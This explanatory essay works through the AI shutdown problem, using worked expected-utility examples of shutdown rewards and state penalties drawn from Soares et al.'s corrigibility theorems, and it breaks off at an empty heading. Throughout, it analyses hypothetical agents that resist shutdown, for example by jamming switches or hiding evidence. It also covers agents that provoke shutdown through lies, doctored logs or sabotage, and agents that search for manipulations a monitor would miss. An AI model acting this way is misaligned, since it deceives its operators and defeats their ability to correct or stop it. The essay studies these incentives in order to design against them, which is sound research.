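# Rewarding an AI for its own shutdown: how utility terms create perverse incentives

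## The shutdown problem and the idea of rewarding shutdown

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when its operators ask it to, does nothing to prevent or provoke the request, and does useful work the rest of the time. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) gave the problem its usual form. Researchers mostly study it with small mathematical models. They write down what an agent values, work out which action scores best, and check whether anybody would want the agent to take it. The mathematics rarely goes beyond weighted averages, but it uses a few terms from decision theory and machine learning.

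### Utility, reward and two kinds of goal

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, a coffee-fetching robot might have a utility function that assigns 10 to hot coffee, 8 to lukewarm coffee and 0 to no coffee. The short route runs through a crowded kitchen, where the robot has a 70 per cent chance of delivering hot coffee and otherwise spills it. The long route has a 90 per cent chance of delivering lukewarm coffee and otherwise delivers none. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the short route and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the long one. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, so this robot takes the long route.

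The numbers in a utility function matter only for comparing options. Doubling every number and adding 5 changes the routes' scores to 19 and 19.4, but the same route still scores higher. A designer can therefore pick any scale for a single utility function, but loses that freedom when combining two into one.

Reward is a related idea from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The learner receives a number at each step, and training pushes it towards behaviour that makes the sum of those numbers large. The system's designer defines the reward to encourage some desired behaviour, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If the coffee robot receives 1 for each cup it delivers, a morning of six cups is worth 6, and a morning that stops after two is worth 2. According to the "reward hypothesis", all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected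 sum of such a signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither affirms nor refutes this, but specifies the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. Utility and reward can differ, because utility depends on what happens in the world, while reward is a number the learner receives.

An agent values a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but an assistant assumes she enjoys them, it will cook her more vegetables when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream.

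The same researchers built a three-state model to see how much harm a small confusion of this sort can do. The agent has to pass through a mildly unpleasant state to reach a large prize, then faces a long wait before it can try again. Suppose the designer's reward credits the unpleasant state with even a little of the value of what it leads to. If the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, the agent maximizes this mistaken reward by staying in the unpleasant state forever, even though no policy does worse on the true reward.

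### Why an agent has a reason to stay on

Suppose the coffee robot has an off switch, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. It would certainly deliver hot coffee if nobody interfered, so carrying on as normal has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot can also jam the switch first, which causes a short delay and reduces the coffee's value from 10 to 9. Jamming therefore has an expected utility of 9, which is higher than 8, so the robot jams the switch. Its utility function contains nothing about survival, so staying on is purely an instrumental goal.

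The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument about a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) held that such a robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) addresses the common reply that someone can always pull the plug. An unplugged robot wins no games, so being unplugged has very low utility and the robot has reason to prevent it. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, the robot has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because a utility function that counts only chess games puts no negative weight on murder.

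The coffee version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that a machine will tend to preserve itself because it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the tendency is innate or people put it there. He was answering the view, also reported in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody explicitly programs it to protect itself. Russell later extended his claim to "more or less" any definite objective. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) points out that this hedge is important, since an agent whose objective is to be off is an exception.

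The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument into a thesis called instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists survival as one of these means, even for an agent that does not value survival for its own sake.

The scope of the argument is disputed. An agent can have a reason to stay on without acting on it. If there were only a 5 per cent chance that the owner would press the switch, carrying on would score 9.5 and jamming the switch 9, so the robot would leave the switch alone. (The two options score the same at 10 per cent.) Gallow emphasises this difference between having a reason and acting on it in *Instrumental Divergence*. He notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because he doesn't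 value the wealth more than the time it would take. He then models an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it is more likely than chance to choose options that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or open up more choices later, but he finds no such bias towards survival as such.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out and then questions a more worrying result from Turner and colleagues. They represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it can reach no other state. Agents that maximise their average reward therefore tend to avoid it. For this to lead to humanity losing control, the agents would also have to treat disempowering everyone as necessary for staying on.

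Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals, and that some, such as respecting people's preferences, may count against resisting shutdown. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals. So an argument about shutdown in general does not automatically apply to the cases where shutdown would matter most.

These objections affect how many agents would resist shutdown and how dangerous their resistance would be, but they do not change the robot's calculation. If an agent's utility function counts only its unfinished work, and it can easily disable a switch that someone may well press, it does better by disabling the switch. The shutdown problem remains for any designer who cannot rule out building such an agent.

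This matters only if a machine can interfere with its off switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, with an imagined agent called Robot. MuZero does not know that people could turn it off and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends almost entirely on what they want. Robot knows about the switch and can disable it, so the outcome also depends on Robot's goals. Agents with web access or robot limbs might make threats, copy themselves to new servers or block access to their power source. Soares and colleagues add that an agent could manipulate its programmers into not pressing the shutdown button, or build new agents that have no button.

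### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues treat shutting down on request as one part of a broader property, corrigibility. By their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault, and preserves its makers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

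They also want more than an agent that tries to resist and fails. Suppose a designer adds a penalty for deceiving the programmers. If the agent still gains when they believe something false, it now gains by searching for a way to mislead them that falls outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather the agent had no such incentive in the first place, and so they state their requirements as conditions on the utility function:

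1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when its operators ask, which in the model means when they press a shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the request.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the request, either by pressing the button itself or by getting someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if those agents obey shutdown requests too.
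5. Otherwise, the agent does its task as well as it can.

The task utility, written U_N, is the part of the utility function that scores the ordinary task. Soares and colleagues describe it as the programmers' first attempt to specify their own goals, and say it shouldn't be trusted because it may be flawed. This is why the programmers include a shutdown button.

Much of the difficulty comes from the fifth requirement, since a brick nearly meets the first four. Thornley keeps this requirement for a practical reason, which is that if safe agents are useless, developers may build agents that are useful but not safe.

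The third requirement is contentious, and Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is bad in an agent whose actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That seems right for an agent that honestly warns its operators about a fault. But an agent can also bring about the shutdown request through deceit, provocation or harm, or by pressing the button itself. A designer needs some version of the third requirement to rule out such behavior.

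Defining shutdown is itself difficult. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, divides the work into two parts. The first is to find a utility function whose best attainable outcome really is a safe suspension to disk, with no hidden copy left running to pursue the old goal. The second is to combine that function with the task utility so that pressing the button changes which one the agent follows, while the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the press. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues assume the first part is solved, admit that this is unrealistic, and work on the second. They use the button as a toy model of correction in general and do not expect anyone to attach it to a real machine.

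All of this assumes an agent that maximises a stated objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, though risk-aversion and goods that are hard to compare have led some philosophers to rival theories. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, gives a reason to expect advanced systems to come close to following expected utility theory. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and fix such inconsistencies in their own preferences.

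Researchers disagree about whether trained systems are like this, and tests of how language models respond to shutdown instructions have not settled the question. Conitzer observes that the goal in a language model's prompt is only one influence on its output. Training may also produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective in every situation where its makers evaluate it but does something else in others. Thornley requires only that agents act as if they know about the switch and have a goal, not that they literally want anything. The theoretical models are safest read as showing what an objective gives a system reason to do if the system comes close to maximising it. They do not establish how many real systems meet that condition.

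### A reward for complying

The coffee robot jams its switch because it scores 0 when its owner turns it off. A designer might try to fix this by adding a shutdown reward, a fixed amount of utility that the agent gets for shutting down after a request, and leaving the task utility unchanged. This is appealing because nobody has to correct the flaws in the task utility first, and an agent that has received the request now has a reason to comply.

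The agent can also anticipate the reward before anyone asks it to shut down. It still gains by preventing the request if the reward is too small compared with the value of its work, and it gains by causing the request if the reward is too large.

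## A fixed reward for shutting down when asked

Soares and colleagues proved both halves of this claim in a three-step model. First, the agent acts. Next, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent acts again, either shutting down or doing something else.

The agent's first action can change how likely its owner is to press the shutdown button. A robot that is making coffee might estimate the chance at 10 per cent, but its estimate will be much higher if it has just set fire to the curtains. The agent knows what it will do at the last step whether or not the owner presses the button, so it can work backwards and choose the first action with the highest expected utility.

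The programmers have to combine the task utility, U_N, with a shutdown utility, U_S. In the simplest version U_S takes only two values: c_high if the last action is a shutdown and c_low if it is anything else, with c_high the larger of the two. The combined utility function, U, switches between them:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S if somebody presses it

This design does make the agent shut down once somebody has pressed the button, however promising its unfinished work was, because U_N no longer counts. It works for any values of c_high and c_low, as long as c_high is greater than c_low.

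The size of c_high matters before the point where the button might be pressed, because the agent then faces a gamble between one branch that yields the value of the task and another that yields c_high. If one branch yields more, the agent has a reason to make that branch more likely.

Lowering c_low, the payoff for ignoring the button, doesn't help, because the agent already expects to shut down after a press and so never expects to receive c_low. Only the reward for complying affects whether it tries to prevent or cause the press.

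### A worked example

Suppose the task is worth 10 units of utility, and the agent estimates a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown request if it simply does its work. It could also manipulate that chance, either by engineering a request, which raises the chance to 90 per cent but reduces its utility by 1 through lost work, or by preventing one, which lowers the chance to zero but reduces its utility by 0.2.

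If the shutdown reward is 12, honest work has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2. Engineering the shutdown request has a higher expected utility, 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7, so the agent does that instead.

If the reward is 5, the agent has no incentive to engineer a shutdown request, but honest work now yields only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Preventing the request yields 9.8, so the agent gives up a little of its work to make sure that nobody asks it to shut down.

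| Shutdown reward | Honest work | Preventing the request | Engineering the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.7 |

The agent works honestly if the reward for shutting down is between 8 and 10.125, such as 9. At 8, it is indifferent between working honestly and preventing the shutdown request. At 10.125, it is indifferent between working honestly and deliberately causing the request.

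### The two theorems

The same comparison works with symbols in place of the numbers. Let v be the value of the task if the agent works honestly and nobody presses the button, and let p be the chance of a press in that case. A manipulative action costs k, which reduces the value of the task to v − k, and changes the chance of a press to q. The expected utilities are:

- honest work: (1 − p) × v + p × c_high
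- manipulation: (1 − q) × (v − k) + q × c_high

Subtracting the honest total from the manipulative one gives the agent's gain from manipulation:

gain = (p − q) × (v − c_high) − (1 − q) × k

The left-hand part is the amount of probability the agent shifts from the shutdown branch to the work branch, multiplied by how much larger the payoff is on the work branch. If the agent makes a press more likely, p − q is negative, and the agent gains when c_high is the larger payoff. The right-hand part is the loss from manipulating, which the agent incurs only if nobody presses the button.

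Theorem 1 concerns actions that make a press less likely, so that q is smaller than p. The gain is positive whenever

c_high < v − k × (1 − q) / (p − q).

A low enough shutdown reward makes the action worthwhile, however much utility the AI gives up to take it. With the numbers above, the action is worthwhile if the shutdown reward is below 10 − 0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = 8.

Theorem 2 concerns actions that make a press more likely, so that q is larger than p. The gain is positive whenever

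c_high > v + k × (1 − q) / (q − p).

Here the limit is 10 + 1 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 10.125. If the reward is higher, the agent will give up other utility to get itself switched off.

Soares and colleagues prove Theorem 1 and note that the other proof is symmetric. The algebra is symmetric, but the agent's expected loss of utility from manipulation is quite different in the two cases. An agent that prevents the press expects to stay in the work branch, so it loses nearly all the utility that the manipulation destroys there, while an agent that causes the press expects to leave that branch, where the damage to its task no longer counts. If an action makes the press certain, then q = 1 and the expected loss is zero. Any shutdown reward above v is then enough to motivate the action, no matter how much it damages the task.

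The lower limit depends heavily on how likely a shutdown request is. If the agent put the chance at 1 per cent, it would gain so little by preventing the request that even a reward of zero would be enough to stop it from doing so. The upper limit would barely move, from 10.125 to about 10.11. So an agent that doesn't expect a request has little reason to tamper with its button, unless the reward makes shutdown worth more than the work.

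Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the range of safe rewards also shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating people. If both manipulative actions reduced its utility by a tenth as much, the range would narrow from 8–10.125 to 9.8–10.0125. As these losses approach zero, the only safe reward left is the one that exactly balances the two branches. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to manipulate people that lose it less utility, so a reward that is safe for one agent may not be safe for a more capable successor.

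The LessWrong post *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* uses a casino example to show that all this follows from ordinary expected-value arithmetic. A coin toss that pays $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. If the casino offers to raise the chance of winning $100 to six in ten in exchange for cutting the lower prize to $9, the gambler should accept, because the bet is then worth $63.60. If the $100 stands for the shutdown reward, the gambler is like an agent that does its task less well to make shutdown more likely. The gambler should also accept a change to the original bet that cuts the top prize to $90 but raises the chance of winning it to three in four, which makes the bet worth $70. If the top prize stands for the task, the gambler is like an agent that does its task less well to make shutdown less likely.

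The theorems don't show that a manipulative action is always available. An agent that cannot affect the button will work honestly at any reward. Some actions that fit the inequalities also aren't manipulative. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make sure a new subagent is corrigible, which reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. Nobody would want to rule out that behaviour. Similarly, an honest report of a fault has the same form as the behaviour in Theorem 2, because it takes working time and makes a press more likely.

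### How an agent can engineer the request

The simplest way for the agent to get the reward is to press the shutdown button itself, or to build something that presses it. Designers can try to prevent this by putting the button out of reach, but the agent still gains if a human presses it. It might try to persuade its operators to do so, or deceive them by reporting a nonexistent fault or doctoring its logs to look dangerous. It might also become dangerous so that they shut it down.

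Soares and colleagues warn about this last possibility. If the reward is high enough and the agent cannot press the button itself, it may do deliberate harm to convince its programmers to press it. (Threats are another route, and matter most for an agent that wants nothing except to be shut down.)

Harm is useful to the agent because people install a shutdown button to stop a machine that is doing damage, and they intend to press it when they see damage. An agent that understands this knows at least one reliable way to get switched off. The operators can't remove the incentive by resolving not to respond, because the button would then be useless in an emergency.

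A task utility that gives harm a very low score can still fail to prevent this, because the combined function uses U_N only if nobody presses the button. Take the earlier agent, with a task worth 10 and a shutdown reward of 12, and suppose it can choose between a lie and an act of sabotage. The lie lowers U_N to 9.7 and has a 60 per cent chance of bringing about a press, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 9.7 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.08. The sabotage lowers U_N by 50, to −40, but it is so alarming that the operators are 99 per cent certain to press the button. Its expected utility is 0.01 × (−40) + 0.99 × 12 = 11.48, so the agent prefers sabotage to the lie, and prefers both to honest work, which has an expected utility of 10.2.

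If the operators pressed the button only 95 per cent of the time, sabotage would yield 9.4 and the agent would choose the lie. The operators' vigilance therefore makes sabotage more attractive. Worse harms also tend to be more likely to provoke a response, so the penalty in U_N can count least when it is largest.

A designer could close this gap by penalising the agent for damage whether or not anybody presses the button. But the penalty would have to come from a function that detects the damage, and the programmers included a button because they didn't trust U_N to do that. The agent would have a reason to look for harms that alarm people but that U_N doesn't detect.

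### The "stop button" video

The science communicator Robert Miles gave the popular statement of the dilemma in *AI "stop button" problem* (2017), a video for the YouTube channel Computerphile. A robot is on its way to make a cup of tea, a baby is in its path, and somebody wants to press the robot's stop button. According to Summify's online summary of the video, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, the robot fights to protect its tea if the reward for the button is smaller than the reward for the tea. If the rewards are equal, the robot may shut itself down immediately because that is quicker and easier. If it can't reach the button, it manipulates the person who can into pressing it.

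If a robot gets the same reward for shutting down when asked as for completing its task, uncertainty about completing the task is enough to make it prefer shutdown. The coffee robot gets 10 for delivering hot coffee, but its best route has an expected utility of only 7.2 because it might fail to deliver anything. A viewer commenting under Boing Boing's *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem* reasonably asked why a robot would prefer the quick and easy option unless somebody had programmed it to value speed and ease. The robot doesn't need to value either one. If it gets 10 for shutting down after a press and can press the button itself, pressing has a higher expected utility than trying to deliver the coffee.

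Miles retold the story in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), with a vase in place of the baby. He described a smarter robot that behaves as its owner wants until the owner can no longer switch it off, and only then pursues its goal regardless. This is an example of Theorem 1, because the robot gives up a little time to walk round the vase and so keep its owner from pressing the button. When the shutdown reward is worth more than the tea, the robot instead has a reason to knock the vase over while its owner is looking.

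### Does the agent have to be indifferent to manipulation?

Thornley later derived a similar result from assumptions that don't require the agent to have a utility function. In Thorstad's account, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. The assumptions are that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better prospects, that it plans by reasoning backwards, and that it cares about tampering with the button only because of what follows. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects afterwards. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal governance of AI agents, points out a trade-off in Thornley's results: patience and the ability to discriminate between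 options make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it describes agents that have been asked to stop, because a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would normally rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A shutdown request may also be evidence of danger, since people who urgently want a machine switched off may have seen a catastrophe coming. An agent that cares about avoiding catastrophe, or about respecting what people want, could therefore have good reason not to dodge the request.

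But the agent in the three-step model already resembles the dog. It would rather carry on working, and it stops when told to. The problem arises earlier, while the agent can still influence whether anyone tells it to stop. A dog that gets steak every time it drops a piece of rubbish has a reason to go looking for rubbish. The information in a request doesn't help either, because after a press the combined function gives c_high for shutting down, whatever the request revealed. Thorstad's argument shows that an agent with other concerns might avoid the problem, but it doesn't show this for an agent whose only reason to comply is a fixed reward.

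The designer might try to add such a concern by giving the reward only for requests that the agent did not engineer. This requires a definition of engineering that includes faked faults and staged accidents but excludes honest fault reports. The inequality in Theorem 2 can't provide one because it covers all three. Thornley also argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to manipulating its button. Thorstad replies that nobody would need to train this specific aversion unless the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That reply is weaker when the shutdown reward is large, because the reward gives the agent a motive to manipulate people even if it had none before.

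### A reward that goes out of date

Even if a safe reward exists, the designer has to set it before the agent starts work, and may not know then how much the task will be worth. That value can also change a great deal as the agent works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is indifferent to shutdown at first and then wins the lottery. The money lets it achieve far more of its goal, so it now has a reason to prevent its shutdown. If it had suffered a serious loss instead, it would have a reason to cause its shutdown.

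Suppose the designer of the earlier agent chose a reward of 9, which was safe when the task was worth 10. If the agent's prospects improve and the task becomes worth 20, honest work yields 18.9 and preventing the shutdown request yields 19.8. If a setback instead lowers the task's value to 6, honest work yields 6.3 and engineering the request yields 8.6, so the setback alone gives the agent a reason to provoke its operators into shutting it down.

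With the other numbers unchanged, the safe range runs from 8 to 10.125 when the task is worth 10, from 18 to 20.125 when it is worth 20, and from 4 to 6.125 when it is worth 6. These ranges don't overlap, so any fixed reward will be outside the safe range in at least two of the three cases.

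## A penalty for having been asked

When the shutdown reward is 12 and the task is worth 10, the agent gains by getting someone to ask it to shut down. The designer can respond with a state penalty, under which the agent loses a fixed amount of utility, P, once anyone makes that request, whether or not it then complies.

Suppose P is 3 and ignoring a request is worth 0. Without the penalty, an agent that has received a request gets 12 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. With the penalty, it gets 9 or −3. The difference is 12 in both cases, so the agent has as much reason to comply as before. But an agent that has not yet received a request now compares 9 with the 10 it expects from its work, so it no longer has a reason to provoke its operators.

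In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the penalty subtracts the same constant from c_high and c_low. This doesn't change how the shutdown utility ranks outcomes, but it lowers the value of the request branch relative to the branch where nobody presses the button.

This is what happens to the earlier agent, which starts with a 10 per cent chance of a request. It can raise the chance to 90 per cent at a cost of 1, or lower it to zero at a cost of 0.2:

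| State penalty | Honest work | Preventing the request | Engineering the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

A penalty of 3 also lowers the value of sabotage to this agent from 11.48 to 8.51, and the value of lying from 11.08 to 9.28, so honest work is now worth more than either. The designer didn't have to define sabotage or lying, because the penalty depends only on whether somebody made a request, which is much easier to record than whether the agent did something wrong beforehand.

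### Why not offer a smaller reward?

In the three-step model, a reward of 12 with a penalty of 3 leads to the same behavior as a reward of 9, so the designer could drop the penalty and offer the smaller reward.

The penalty matters more in a design where the task still counts after the request. If an agent can ignore the request, finish its work and score 10, a reward of 9 is too small to make it stop. A reward of 12 is big enough, but it also makes a request worth more than the work. Adding a penalty of 3 gives the agent 9 if it complies, 7 if it ignores the request and 10 if the request never comes, so it complies when asked but would slightly rather not be asked. Because the penalty applies whether or not the agent complies, whether it obeys depends only on the size of the reward, while whether it wants the request depends on the reward minus the penalty.

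The penalty's permanence matters in this design. If the penalty applied only while a request stood, an agent asked to shut down could get 9 by complying or nearly 10 by persuading its operators to withdraw the request. With a permanent penalty, the agent gets only 7 if it returns to work, so it has no reason to argue.

A very large penalty, meant to stop the agent from provoking a shutdown request, would give it a strong incentive to prevent one. With a penalty of 100, the agent would still shut down when asked, because −88 is better than −100. But honest work would be worth only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−88) = 0.2, so the agent would give up as much as 9.8 of its 10 units of work to ensure that the request never came.

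### How exact the penalty has to be

The agent works honestly if the request state is worth between 8 and 10.125. With a reward of 12, the penalty P must therefore be between 1.875 and 4. If P is smaller, the agent engineers the request, and if P is larger, the agent prevents the request.

The two branches balance exactly when P is 2. Soares and colleagues get the same balance without a penalty by setting c_high equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. The corresponding state penalty is the amount by which the reward exceeds that maximum.

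How far P can stray from 2 depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating people. With the probabilities in the example, the limits are:

- lowest safe penalty = 2 − 0.125 × the cost of engineering the request
- highest safe penalty = 2 + 10 × the cost of preventing it

The multipliers come from the inequalities in Theorems 1 and 2. Lowering the costs brings both limits closer to 2:

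| Cost of engineering | Cost of preventing | Lowest safe penalty | Highest safe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9875 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.99875 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.999875 | 2.01 |

If each action subtracts 0.01 from utility, the penalty must be between about 2.00 and 2.10. Footnote 5 of *Corrigibility* describes the same narrowing for the reward.

The agent has no reason to stage an accident, but it has a reason to prevent a shutdown request or avoid hearing one. Some ways of doing this take very little effort. The agent could turn down the microphone through which its operators give orders, or leave its most alarming work until they have gone home. With a penalty of 3, it gains from any action that rules out a request and otherwise lowers its utility by less than 0.1.

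The limits also depend on how likely a request already is. Suppose the operators become suspicious, so that an agent working honestly now faces a 50 per cent chance of a request. The highest safe penalty falls from 4 to 2.4. With a penalty of 3, honest work is worth 9.5 and preventing the request is still worth 9.8, so the agent starts to avoid requests. Its task and abilities haven't changed. The penalty has become unsafe because the operators stopped trusting the agent, which is when they are most likely to want the button.

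The penalty can also discourage honest warnings. Suppose the agent notices a fault in itself, and that reporting it would take no working time but would raise the chance of a shutdown request to 90 per cent. With a penalty of 3, reporting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and saying nothing is worth 9.9, so the agent says nothing. Without the penalty, reporting would be worth 11.8, but so would reporting a fault that did not exist, if the operators believed it. With a penalty of exactly 2, the agent gets 10 whatever it says, so it has no reason to deceive its operators about the fault or to tell them about it. A state penalty can't give the agent a reason to report real faults without also giving it a reason to raise false alarms.

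### When the task's value changes

The balance point is the reward minus the value of the task, so it changes whenever that value changes. Suppose the designer chose a penalty of 3 when the task was worth 10.

If the task becomes worth 15, honest work yields 14.4 and preventing the request yields 14.8, so the agent resists. If the task's value falls to 4, honest work yields 4.5 and engineering the request yields 8.4, so the agent seeks the request. The penalties that would have worked are very different:

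| Value of the task | Safe penalties | What the agent does with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.875 to 10 | Engineers the request |
| 10 | 1.875 to 4 | Works honestly |
| 15 | −3.125 to −1 | Prevents the request |

If the task is worth 15, only a negative penalty is safe, so the designer would have to give the agent a bonus for being asked. A positive penalty would strengthen the agent's existing reason to resist.

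If the agent can still earn utility from the task after the request, it also stops obeying. Shutting down is worth 9, while ignoring the request and finishing the work is worth 15 − 3 = 12. The penalty doesn't change which option is worth more, because it applies to both. Only a larger reward for shutting down would make the agent comply, and the designer would then have to change the penalty too.

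A penalty of 3 is safe as long as the task is worth between 8.875 and 11. Suppose the designer knows only that the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12. The penalty then has about a 53 per cent chance of being safe, and no other fixed penalty has a better chance. If each manipulative action lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01, the best available chance drops to about 2.5 per cent. The designer's uncertainty about the task's value is therefore a much more serious problem when the agent is good at manipulating people.

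Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, explains that designers cannot scale the two utility functions to be equally attractive, because they cannot foresee the best policies the AI will be able to find. The same problem applies to P, since an agent can raise the value of its task by thinking of a better method, without a lottery win or other luck. According to the article, the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, already replaced the fixed number with an offset that changes with what the agent expects to achieve.

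### Penalising manipulation instead

The state penalty applies to honest and dishonest agents alike. Penalising manipulation itself would leave an honest agent's reward at 12, which would seem fairer, and perhaps safer, but the agent would search for acts that the definition of manipulation misses. Soares and colleagues raise this objection to a penalty for deception. It also applies to the other penalties they consider, for blocking access to the button and for building new agents that have no button.

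In the example, with a reward of 12 and no state penalty, engineering the request is worth 1.5 more than honest work. Suppose the agent loses 10 whenever a monitoring system classifies its behaviour as manipulation. This deters it from acts that the monitor has more than a 15 per cent chance of catching. The agent still gains from less conspicuous acts, so searching for them is worthwhile. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers the threshold to 3 per cent, but no penalty can deter an act that falls outside the monitor's definition of manipulation, because it has no chance of being caught.

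Such an act is worth 1.5 to the agent. If looking for one lowers its utility by 0.03, the agent should look whenever it has more than a 2 per cent chance of success. Most of these searches would fail, but Soares and colleagues think that building a system that runs them is already a mistake.

A state penalty avoids part of this problem. With P at 3, the agent gets less from engineering the request than from honest work, even if nobody catches it, so it has no reason to look for ways to engineer the request. But it can gain up to 0.1 by preventing the request, so it has a reason to look for easy ways to do that. Only a penalty of exactly 2 removes both incentives. The objection to penalties on manipulation therefore also applies to a state penalty that is only close to the right size, though the agent has less to gain.

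The objection is weaker for an agent with limited abilities. If the agent has almost no chance of finding an act that the monitor would miss, it does better to work honestly, and a good monitor may be enough. But the designer has to judge whether the agent is that limited before it finds something the designer didn't think of.

### Happy and sad shutdown

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a draft posted in 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson discussed an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. In a footnote, they suggested a way to treat honest and manipulative agents differently without defining manipulation in advance. The AI would have two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that it wants and one for a "sad" shutdown that it wants to avoid. The operators could then threaten a manipulative AI with the sad button. They thought this might discourage AIs from refusing orders,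 or from harming people in order to be shut down.

They gave no numbers, but the earlier agent can illustrate the threat. Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 12, a sad one is worth 0, and the operators always press the happy button for an honest agent. Engineering a request is worth 11.7 if the operators never realise. If they realise and press the sad button 20 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 9.54, less than the 10.2 from honest work. A detection rate of about 14 per cent would be enough to deter the agent.

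Letting the operators judge the agent's behaviour afterwards has an advantage over a written definition of manipulation, because they can take into account behaviour that nobody anticipated. An agent that honestly reports a fault also fares better than under the state penalty, because the operators can reward the report with a happy shutdown.

But the sad button also gives the agent a strong reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the operators discover that the agent has lied to them and reach for the sad button. The agent will get 0 if they press it and up to 10 if it can stop them and return to work. Under a state penalty of 3, the same agent would get 9 if they pressed the button, so it would have much less to gain by stopping them. The two-button design makes resistance most valuable to the agent when its operators have just caught it misbehaving. The agent could also try to reach the happy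 button first, or hide the evidence that would lead them to press the sad one.

The idea does not appear in the published paper, *Shutdown-seeking AI*, where Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving an AI less reward for getting itself shut down by misbehaving than for doing what people want. One way is a "slow shutdown", in which the operators reduce the AI's computing power until it is almost off and would no longer have enough to manipulate anybody or speed up the process. An AI that wants to be fully off might then decide that ordinary work is a better way to get there. This avoids a separate outcome that the AI dreads, but the operators must still be able to cut its computing power while it has a reason to stop them.

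Goldstein and Robinson expect designers to get such details wrong at first. They imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. The designers turn it off and adjust the next version so that it gets less utility from this behaviour than from the work they wanted.

A designer could try to find the right state penalty in the same way, but a penalty that is too large may be harder to notice than one that is too small. If the penalty is too small, the agent gets itself switched off, and the designer learns to raise it. An agent whose penalty is too large avoids requests, perhaps by hiding the evidence of the problem. This is a reason to start with a small penalty and raise it, provided that an agent with too small a penalty will provoke its operators with unpleasant pictures and not with something worse. However, the safe range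 extends much further above 2 than below it, which is a reason to start high. Designers could reasonably choose different penalties depending on whether they get one attempt or several.

### The penalty as one layer among several

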